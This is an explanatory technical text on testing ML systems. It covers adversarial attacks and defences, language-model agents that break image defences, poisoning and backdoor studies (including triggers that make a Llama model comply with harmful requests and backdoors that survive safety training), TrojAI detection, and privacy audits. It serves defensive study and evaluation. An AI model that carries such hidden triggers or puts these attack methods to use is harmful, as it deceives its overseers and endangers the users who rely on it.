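Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two teams may attack the same defence in different ways. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and differ in the loss they use. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. It uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients do not stop it. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models with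 the set and, in all but one case, measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench ranks models by testing each one with AutoAttack. To keep this test reliable, Croce and colleagues accept only models that have generally non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation for each input, because defences without these properties often just make gradient attacks harder. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and want each entry to show the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found.

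In a late 2020 copy of the RobustBench ranking, which used a common test, one defence from a leading 2019 computer vision conference classified 89.16% of unaltered images correctly but only 0.28% under attack. Another, from a leading 2020 machine learning conference, fell from 93.79% to 0.26%. The best model at the time classified 65.87% correctly under attack.

The highest scores among the models that RobustBench now offers for download are:

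| Test images | Bound | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An undefended model scores 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under attack, so these are large gains. But an attacker can still make the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise get right, using changes that most people would miss.

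Progress on RobustBench seems to have slowed. The newest models in its download list date from 2024, as do the newest of the 186 ranked models covered in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *VanillaBench* gives the top CIFAR-10 score as 75.28%, for a model called MeanSparse. RobustBench's download list puts MeanSparse second, at 73.10%, so which model leads depends on the list used.

### Faults in the attack software

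Most testers download their attacks from a software library, and Cinà and colleagues found that the choice of library can determine the result. They ran 102 attacks on nine neural networks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and set the same limit on model runs and gradient calculations for each attack. For each network, they combined the best results of all the attacks into one curve of accuracy against the bound. They then scored each attack by how closely its curve followed the combined one.

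APGD, an improved form of PGD that AutoAttack also uses, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library but 26% in ART, an IBM library that the US defence research agency DARPA supported through its GARD programme. Cinà and colleagues say such gaps often come from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Other attacks crashed under particular conditions. A company that tested its classifier with the weak version of APGD could have reported a robust accuracy well above the true figure without doing anything that looked wrong.

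The scores measure closeness to the best result among these 102 attacks, so even a perfect score would not rule out a stronger attack. Members of the same research group also developed σ-zero, one of the four best-performing attacks. This does not affect the comparison between libraries, because it tested both versions of APGD on the same networks. Before they start, testers can quickly check their software by attacking an undefended CIFAR-10 model with a bound of 8/255. The model's accuracy should fall to roughly 0%, and if it doesn't, the software is at fault.

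### Whether language models can break defences

If a language model could design adaptive attacks, many more developers could run a serious test. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well models can do this. They found 211 varied papers that proposed a defence and came with code, but most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work. The 46 papers with code that ran gave them 51 working implementations. They added 24 exercises from a Google teaching course, which are real defences rewritten to be easy to read.

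The language model, working as an agent that can run code, receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much each image may be altered. It must produce altered images within that limit. The defence counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy falls to less than half of what it achieves on unaltered images. This threshold is coarse, since a defence claimed to keep 80% accuracy under attack would usually count as unbroken if its accuracy fell to 50%, even though the claim was badly wrong.

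The March 2025 version of the paper shows where the agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best at attacking real defences, got 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could attack and obtained gradients for 22. A single-step attack worked on 13 and PGD on 11. When gradients were masked, it never found a correct fix, and this is the part of the job where testers most need an expert. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

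Scores were higher in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%. On the exercises the two were almost level, at 79% and 75%, so success on tidy code is a poor guide to success on real code. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises.

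Those models are now more than a year old, so the figures probably understate what current models can do. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that designed new white-box attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that new defences should have to withstand such attacks before their robustness claims are accepted. Its targets were language models, so the result does not show that agents have become equally good at breaking image defences.

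### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best under these tests is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images. The aim is to keep the average loss small even after the attacker has done as much damage as the bound allows:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max L(f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), where each ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

In each round, the developer runs PGD on a batch of training images and adjusts the parameters so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Some versions need less computation but can fail abruptly. In the same 2025 comparison of networks at different bounds, a network trained with one such method, FreeAT, kept 28.04% accuracy at 12/255 but 0.00% at 16/255, while one trained with full PGD kept 22.29% at 16/255.

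Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel measured this drop by comparing robust models with undefended ones of the same design. On average, the robust models were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 bound, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 average is based on only ten models, because Bunzel often could not find a published accuracy for an undefended model of exactly the same design.

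The drop in accuracy affects everyone who uses the system, whether or not anybody attacks it. If the benefits office checked 10,000 documents a year, a drop of eight points would mean 800 more wrong decisions, many of which would delay honest applicants. The office would have to measure the drop on its own documents, since results from photographs of frogs and lorries may not hold for passports. It could then compare the extra errors with the number of altered forgeries it expects.

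Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. In a RobustBench example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, an ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across the benchmark's full range of corruptions. Fog is an unfavourable case, but attackers can choose such cases. Talluri cites a 2023 study that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths and found that, in the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

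### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, so a better attack could always lower its score. Randomised smoothing provides proofs called certificates, which Rubinstein later worked on. The developer makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. The noise on each pixel value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

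The proof depends on how much the noisy copies of two similar images overlap. Suppose the classifier gives the winning label to at least a share p of all possible noisy copies. If the attacker moves the image by an L2 distance r, most of the noisy copies he could produce are ones that the original image could also have produced, so he can change only some of the votes. In the worst case, the winning label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The label still has a majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true for every r smaller than

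R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.5, and the lower bound on the winning share is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and the certified radius R is about 1.16.

Testers cannot try every possible noisy copy, so they estimate p from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. If the classifier gives the same answer for all 688 random copies, they can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. The radius grows slowly as copies are added, and 10,000 copies that all get the same answer would raise it to about 1.6.

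A certified radius of 1.16 covers only small changes when they are spread across the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, so an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by about 0.021, or roughly 5/255. The usual test allows changes of up to 8/255 per value, which can move the image a distance of 1.74, beyond the certified radius. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius allows an equal change of less than one brightness step per value. Turning a document slightly or photographing it in different light usually changes the pixels far more than that, so the certificate does not apply, even though a person would see the same passport.

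The certificate also guarantees only that the decision stays the same, so a wrong decision to pass a fake passport can be certified too. Each document must be certified separately, which takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the model. Adding more noise to get a larger radius usually makes the classifier less accurate. The guarantee applies to the vote over noisy copies, so it doesn't hold if the office saves time by running the underlying classifier only once. Certification software can also be faulty. Talluri reports that the SoundnessBench benchmark exposed bugs in three established programs that verify neural networks by other mathematical methods.

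## Testing for poisoned training data and hidden triggers

The benefits office postponed its backdoor test, partly because it retrained its classifier only once a year. Suppose it now retrains every month. An evasion test, which alters inputs, will not show whether somebody has tampered with the training data, and an ordinary accuracy test probably won't either.

### How poisoned examples change a model

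Training lowers the average loss over all the examples, so each example has some influence on the result. A very simple classifier might give each document an irregularity score from 0 to 10 and call it forged if the score is above a threshold. If the 100 genuine documents in the training set average 2 and the forgeries average 8, training puts the threshold halfway between the two averages, at 5. If a fraudster then adds 25 forgeries that score 8 and are labeled "genuine", the average for that label rises to 3.2, the threshold moves to 5.6, and forgeries scoring between 5 and 5.6 pass as genuine.

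The office will notice this damage if it tests the classifier on documents whose labels it trusts, because the classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary forgeries.

A backdoor is harder to notice. Suppose the fraudster's mislabelled forgeries all have a small blue dot in one corner, and the classifier can take the dot into account. Training can fit these examples by giving the dot a large negative weight:

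score = irregularity − 5 − 10d

Here d is 1 if the dot is present and 0 if it isn't, and a positive total means "forged". A forgery with an irregularity of 8 scores 3, so the classifier catches it. With the dot, it scores −7 and passes. The last term is zero for documents without the dot, so accuracy on them is unchanged. The office's test documents have no blue dots, and nobody would think to add one.

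Real networks have no separate input for a dot, so they must learn to detect it from the pixels, but large ones usually have enough spare capacity to do this. A tester who knows the trigger can measure the backdoor by the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger and the accuracy on inputs without it, both of which attackers want to be high.

Poisoned training examples can have correct labels. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, describes backdoors in PDF malware detectors. The evaluators added a trigger to harmless files and kept the label "harmless", so checking the labels would not have revealed the poisoning. The detector learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a harmless file, so an attacker could get malware past it by adding the trigger.

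An attacker with access to a model can plant a hidden trigger without tampering with the training data. In one method the report describes, researchers edited a language model's parameters directly, using only 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts, and often achieved success rates near 100%.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed share of a language model's training data, such as 0.1%. This assumption makes larger models look harder to poison, because they train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

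Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a fixed number of poisoned documents instead. The team came mainly from AISI, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They repeated each run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

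Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. This effect is harmless, and researchers can measure it right after pretraining, whereas testing whether a model complies with harmful requests usually requires further training.

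The team appended the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how much the perplexity of each model's output rose. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and in this test a rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

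The blue dot example suggests why extra clean data gives so little protection. Documents without the dot don't depend on its weight, so adding more of them doesn't push that weight back towards zero. Language models are far more complicated, and Souly and colleagues only hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the attack.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack, and the model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

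In its account of the study, Anthropic claims the pretraining result only for simple backdoors that produce low-stakes behaviour. A backdoor that makes an agent misuse its tools in particular circumstances might need many more documents. The study also did not test models larger than 13 billion parameters or show that an attacker could get the documents into a real company's training data.

It also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training developers do before release. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. But *Sleeper Agents* (2024), cited by Reese and colleagues, found that backdoors survived safety training and that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Those backdoors did not come from pretraining, however,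 and Souly's team considers the evidence on persistence inconclusive.

### Checking where the data came from

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes two attacks that could let outsiders get text and images into large training sets, and examines their feasibility on ten popular datasets. Many such datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. When a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and put new content at the old address. The other attack targets sites that dataset builders copy at predictable times. The attacker edits a page just before it is copied, so the copy keeps the edit even if a moderator reverses it an hour later.

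Souly's team cites an estimate by Carlini's group that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a dataset commonly used to train language models. That share of Dolma is well over a thousand times the share that 250 documents took up in the largest model's training data. In 2023, though, Carlini's group knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

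Developers can use a simple hash check to defend against expired domains. Whoever compiles the list publishes a hash of each item, a short code computed from its contents, and the downloader rejects anything that no longer matches. Carlini's group supplied patches that added such checks to the most popular download tool. For sites copied on a schedule, dataset builders can copy the pages in random order, or wait before including an edit and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in the meantime.

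A matching hash shows only that an item has not changed since the hash was recorded, so an item that was already poisoned will still pass. Hash checks also reject pages that their owners have legitimately updated, so developers lose some good data.

The benefits office can do more, because it knows who uploaded each document. It can hold back uploads from accounts it later links to fraud and limit how many documents one applicant contributes. The office has to keep those records and have an examiner confirm labels, which takes far more work per document than computing a hash. For the agent's downloaded language model, the office has no training data to check. It can verify that the file is the one its publisher released, but the publisher may have been careless or dishonest.

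### Searching for a trigger

If testers have only the finished model, they can try to reconstruct a trigger from it. This is called trigger inversion, and for an image classifier it resembles an evasion attack in which one alteration has to work on many images. For each possible output t, the testers look for a pattern p and a mask m, which says where to put the pattern, that solve:

minimise (1/n) Σ L(f_θ((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·p), t) + λ Σ m

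The first part is small when the pattern makes the model classify all n test images as t. The second part penalises large masks, with weight λ. In a clean model, it usually takes a large patch to get every image classified as a "stop sign". If a tiny patch is enough for one class while every other class needs a large one, that class is suspicious.

The search takes a lot of computation because testers run it once for every class. If the trigger affects only images of one class, they have to run it for every pair of source and target classes, which means 14,280 runs for a classifier with 120 classes.

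The penalty on size also means the search can miss triggers that are not small patches, such as a colour filter over the whole photograph or a meaningful feature like a red car. Attackers can also split a trigger between a picture and its accompanying text so that neither part works alone. Searching for both parts together raised the detection score on one benchmark of such backdoors from 0.6 to 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

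Testers may recover a trigger without recognising it. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify recovered triggers from eight options. For one entry, 82% recognised a smiley face, but only 5% recognised an elephant-skin texture, which is lower than the rate expected from random guessing.

Triggers made of words are harder to search for than triggers made of pixels, because testers cannot change a word by a small amount. A tool called BAIT therefore looks for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to answer the trigger with a fixed sentence will tend to complete that sentence once given its first word, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for continuations that the model produces with unusual confidence across many harmless prompts. Its developers report an average score of 0.98 across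 experiments covering 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of older methods. Because BAIT relies on a fixed response, it would probably miss a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in a different way each time.

### Inspecting weights and activations

A backdoor leaves traces in a model's weights, which testers can examine without running the model. In a classifier's final layer, for example, each class has its own row of weights. The row for the attacker's target class must produce a high score when the trigger appears with features of any other class, so its weights often add up to an unusually high total. A standard statistical test for outliers can detect this.

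More general detectors compute statistics from all the layers and pass them to a second ML model, which has learned from examples of clean and trojaned models. Checking a new model then takes very little time, but someone must first train or collect the examples, perhaps hundreds of them. The detector gives a probability that the model is trojaned without identifying a trigger to support it, and attackers can adjust the weights to look normal. Reese and colleagues found that the method worked best on small models and much less well on large ones.

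Testing is easier when the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of a public one, because testers can subtract the original's weights and examine only what changed. However, a backdoor already in the original will not show up in the difference.

Signs of a trojan can also appear in a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. TrojAI's evaluators trained simple classifiers called linear probes on the activations of trojaned language models. The probes scored 0.998 on average when the attacker's response had always followed the trigger immediately in training, but 0.865 when it had appeared at a random point later. Each probe was trained on examples of the trojan it was meant to detect, so these results are little evidence of how well probes would detect an unknown one.

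### Retraining and comparing

The office could also train a second classifier without the past month's uploads and compare how the two classify the same documents. If they disagree on many of them, the uploads are worth inspecting. But the comparison will miss a backdoor unless some of the documents contain the trigger, and it will miss any poison that entered earlier. The two models will also differ somewhat even if the uploads are clean, so the office would need several retrained copies to learn how much disagreement is normal.

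TrojAI teams tried a related method for models that arrive without their training data. They trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then used a statistical test to compare the students with it. Discrepancies appeared when the suspect model contained a trojan, and Reese's team counts this among the most successful methods for cases with little data. Training students is practical for a document classifier, but most organisations that only want to use a large language model cannot train several copies of it.

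### The TrojAI programme

Each of these methods does well in its inventors' own tests. TrojAI tested many of them on models the inventors had not seen. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in February 2019, started it in 2020 and added work on removing trojans in 2022. The programme focused on buyers who receive a finished model and cannot see its training data.

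The evaluators, led by NIST, built 19,264 models, about half with trojans. They set accuracy requirements and tried to make the models resist adversarial examples, because a detector might otherwise have just picked out the badly trained models. Early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds covered language tasks, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, from 2024, large language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

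In a typical round, NIST published some labeled models for teams to learn from and kept a test set and a separate holdout set hidden. Teams uploaded a detector packaged with all its software, and the NIST server ran it in a virtual machine with no network connection and returned the scores. If teams had received the test models, they could have examined them by hand, and the results would not have shown whether automatic detection worked. Teams could submit roughly every twelve hours, so they might have learned about the test set by trial and error. NIST used the holdout set to check for this.

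Each detector gave a probability p that a given model contained a trojan. NIST first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, averaged over all models. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% probability of being trojaned scores 4.6 on that model, compared with 2.3 if it gives 90%. Teams soon learned to cap their probabilities, which improved their scores without making the detectors better at finding trojans.

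NIST later made the area under the curve (AUC) its main measure. The curve plots the share of trojaned models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, at every possible alarm threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. AUC and cross-entropy can give very different results. An entry from August 2020 had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times worse than answering 0.5 every time.

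Reese and colleagues list results for 17 rounds in which trigger inversion performed acceptably. The table gives the best result from eight of those rounds:

| Round | Task of the models | Hidden test models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 504 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions | 360 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
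| August 2022 | Detecting objects | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| July 2023 | Crossing a grid without touching lava | 238 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| November 2023 | Detecting Android malware | 120 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| February 2024 | Detecting botnet traffic | 48 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| April 2024 | Generating text (large language models) | 12 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The list leaves out the rounds where trigger inversion did badly, but it still includes the botnet result, which is hardly better than guessing when measured by cross-entropy. Detectors also generalized poorly from one round to another. One team's image detector did well in its own round but badly when the evaluators ran it on models from the rounds before and after. Another team's entries generalized better over time. The evaluators found signs of overfitting to the published models, but no sign that teams had exploited the hidden test set.

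The perfect score for large language models needs the most caution. It rests on twelve models, and the trojans used random sentences as triggers, produced fixed responses, and worked at least 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on a dozen models whose trojans worked less often, and in the worst case, detection fell to about the level of guessing. An attacker with many chances to use a trigger might accept a less reliable one. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker trojans made much less difference, with a median drop in AUC of under 0.05.

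This helps explain why Reese's team reports perfect scores but still calls large language models a "security crisis" and says traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. The programme did not cover the largest models, reasoning models or agents, and attackers can use abstract topics or the course of a conversation as triggers.

False alarms were a problem throughout. Clean models sometimes learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and then respond to a pattern much as a backdoored model would. The report calls these shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker who finds one can exploit it even though nobody planted it.

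The evaluators scored trojan removal with a measure called fidelity, which is the fractional drop in the attack success rate multiplied by the fraction of accuracy the model keeps. If a repair cuts the success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The best image method reached 0.97. On the language-model leaderboard in late 2024, the top entry scored 0.52, and an entry named after NIST's example code scored 0.45. Reese's team considers complete removal an unsolved problem.

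### What an alarm is worth

About half of TrojAI's models had trojans, but the share is probably lower among the models a buyer would encounter. The programme's researchers also ran detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. The true share of trojaned models is unknown, and it strongly affects how likely a flagged model is to contain a trojan.

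Take a detector that catches 95% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and suppose that 1% of models are trojaned. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have trojans and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 clean models, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are correct, or 16%. In general, if s is the share of trojaned models caught, f the share of clean models flagged and b the share of all models with trojans, the share of correct alarms is:

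sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

| Share of models with trojans | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

AUC does not reveal this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common trojans are. A buyer needs to know the false alarm rate at the threshold in use. For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of models are trojaned, the detector could flag no more than about 0.96% of clean models. Showing that with 95% confidence would take around 310 clean test models with no false alarms. If six of the twelve language models in the April 2024 test were clean, flagging none of them would still be compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 39%.

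A second detector can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, 78% of the models flagged by both would have trojans. The mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a natural trojan could cause errors in both. Detectors that use different methods should share fewer mistakes, and TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

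Five of the 9,410 models that the detector passes have trojans, so passing lowers a model's risk of having one from 1% to about 0.05%. That figure applies only to the kinds of trojan used to measure the 95% detection rate.

If the detector flags the office's classifier, the testers should ask for the reconstructed trigger and add it to forgeries that the classifier normally catches. If those forgeries pass, the office has a weakness to fix, whether a fraudster planted it or it arose by accident during training. If the classifier still catches them, the alarm may still be correct, because the search may have reconstructed the trigger badly. The office can then retrain from documents it trusts, which for a small classifier may cost less than finding out whether the alarm was correct.

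## Testing whether a model leaks its data or can be copied

The benefits office trains on documents it trusts, and it has to keep those documents private. If an outsider can tell from the classifier that a particular woman's passport was in the training data, he knows she has applied for benefits. A language model trained on old letters might repeat parts of them, and a forger might copy the classifier. Testers check for these risks with membership inference, data extraction and model extraction tests, respectively.

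### Membership inference

To test for membership inference, evaluators train a model on a random half of some records and hold back the rest. They then use the attack to predict which half each record came from.

The simplest attack guesses that a record was part of the training set if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, because training lowers the loss on the training examples. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried this on a CIFAR-10 image classifier. The attack was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. Some images are so easy that a model classifies them confidently whether or not it trained on them.

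Average accuracy hides this failure. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses for everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first exposes anyone. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members the attack identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly calls members). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack identified 0.0% of members.

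Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), allows for some records being easier than others:

1. Train many "shadow" models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the record in question and half do not.
2. Take the probability p that each shadow model gives to the record's correct label and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)), which roughly follows a normal distribution.
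3. Fit one normal distribution to the models that trained on the record and another to the models that did not.
4. Query the target model, and divide the likelihood of its answer under the first distribution by the likelihood under the second.

Suppose a smudged passport averages 4 on this scale in models that trained on it and 2 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target model gives it 4, the ratio is e², or about 7.4, which is fair evidence of membership. A clean passport might average 6.0 in models that trained on it and 5.9 in models that did not, with the same standard deviation. If the target model gives it 6, the ratio is only 1.005, so the attacker has learned almost nothing, even though the model is more confident about the clean passport.

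With 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its average accuracy was 63.8%, only slightly better than the loss attack's. Each shadow model took six minutes to train, or about 26 hours for all 256 in sequence, so the test is practical for the owner of a small classifier.

### The dispute over language models

Few researchers can afford to train hundreds of copies of a large language model, so they looked for attacks that need only the target's own output. Several reported an AUC of about 0.8. Many of them drew members from before the model's training cutoff and non-members from documents published later, so an attack could do well just by recognising newer topics. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters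 barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed the earlier successes to such differences between members and non-members.

Testers can detect the flaw by training an ordinary classifier on the documents without giving it access to the model. If the classifier can tell members from non-members, an attack could also do so without using any information from the model. *CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids the problem by stopping partway through a model's training and comparing the training documents used before that point with those used after it. Classifiers without access to the model found no difference between the two groups. None of the attacks on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

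These attacks used no shadow models, so they might have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to run LiRA properly. The attack beat random guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Repetition helped the attacker, raising the AUC for a model with 44 million parameters from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained it with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it.

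The most carefully controlled result comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. From each of 7,814 pairs of documents matched for subject area and difficulty, they randomly added one document to the training data. For comparison, they could use the institute's own version of the model, which had trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the inserted documents.

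Even with this near-twin, which no real attacker would have, their main attack identified only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Attacks without a comparison model identified at most 1.6%. Short, formulaic texts were much easier to identify. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of document, they identified 52.0% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. In a smaller experiment, with about 100 pairs for each number of copies, the share of papers identified rose from 6% when the model had seen one copy to 41% for four copies and 79% for eight.

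Showing that a model trained on a whole collection is much easier than showing that it trained on a single document. With the near-twin, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the training at the usual 5% significance level. A publisher might therefore be able to prove that a model trained on its collection, even if someone who wrote a single letter could not prove that the model trained on it. But the publisher would need similar documents that the model had definitely not seen. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on other papers also raised the probability the model gave to papers they had never inserted, and this increase was larger than the effect of inserting a paper.

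### Differential privacy and its audit

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack, including those that nobody has tried yet. It requires that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome A only slightly:

P(A with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(A without it) + δ

If A is the outcome "the attack says that the record was in the training data", the first probability is the true-positive rate and the second is the false-positive rate:

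TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

When ε is 1 and δ is zero, an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most 0.27% of members. When ε is 8, the formula gives 298%, so it sets no limit at that false-positive rate. A developer who says only that a model is "differentially private" has therefore told the buyer very little. The buyer needs to know ε and what counts as a record. If a record is one document and ε is 1, the guarantee for a person who uploaded ten documents weakens to ε = 10.

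Developers usually obtain the guarantee by limiting how much each example can affect an update to the parameters, and then adding random noise. Mistakes in the software can break it, so auditors attack the trained model and turn the formula round:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If δ is zero and an attack identifies 5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9, so a developer who claimed an ε of 2 would be wrong.

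That conclusion assumes that the auditors know both rates exactly. Suppose the attack correctly detected the record in 50 of 1,000 trials with it, and gave one false alarm in 1,000 trials without it. The true-positive rate could be as low as 3.7%, and the false-positive rate as high as 0.56%. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) puts these cautious values into the formula, which gives an ε of at least 1.9, so the result doesn't contradict the developer's claim. With 100,000 trials of each kind and the same observed rates, the lower bound would be about 3.7, which would contradict the claim.

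Auditors also have to choose the attack's threshold before the final trials, because choosing the best one afterwards exaggerates the leak. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) instead reports the highest upper confidence limit across all thresholds as its "empirical epsilon". This is a useful warning for an owner, but it cannot disprove a developer's claim.

Each trial can take a lot of computation. In the general procedure that *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out, a coin flip before each training run decides whether an invented record, called a canary, goes into the data, so 2,000 trials mean training 2,000 models. Newer methods, whose development *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces, plant many canaries in a single run. The tester then uses an attack to guess which canaries went in. If δ is zero and ε is 1, the expected share of correct guesses is at most e / (e + 1), or 73%.

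An audit result can be low because the attack was weak. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) designed canaries that were easier to detect, but they helped less consistently when ε was 1, probably because the added noise hid most of the signal.

### Data extraction

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether the model was trained on it. In data extraction, the attacker tries to get the model to produce the record. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between a text's exposure to one attack and its exposure to the other, so testers need to run both.

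An owner who has the training data can give the model the first 50 tokens of a training text and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. The owner can also plant canaries, such as invented case numbers, in the training data. If the model assigns a higher probability to a planted number than to 999 similar numbers that were not in the data, it has almost certainly memorised the planted number.

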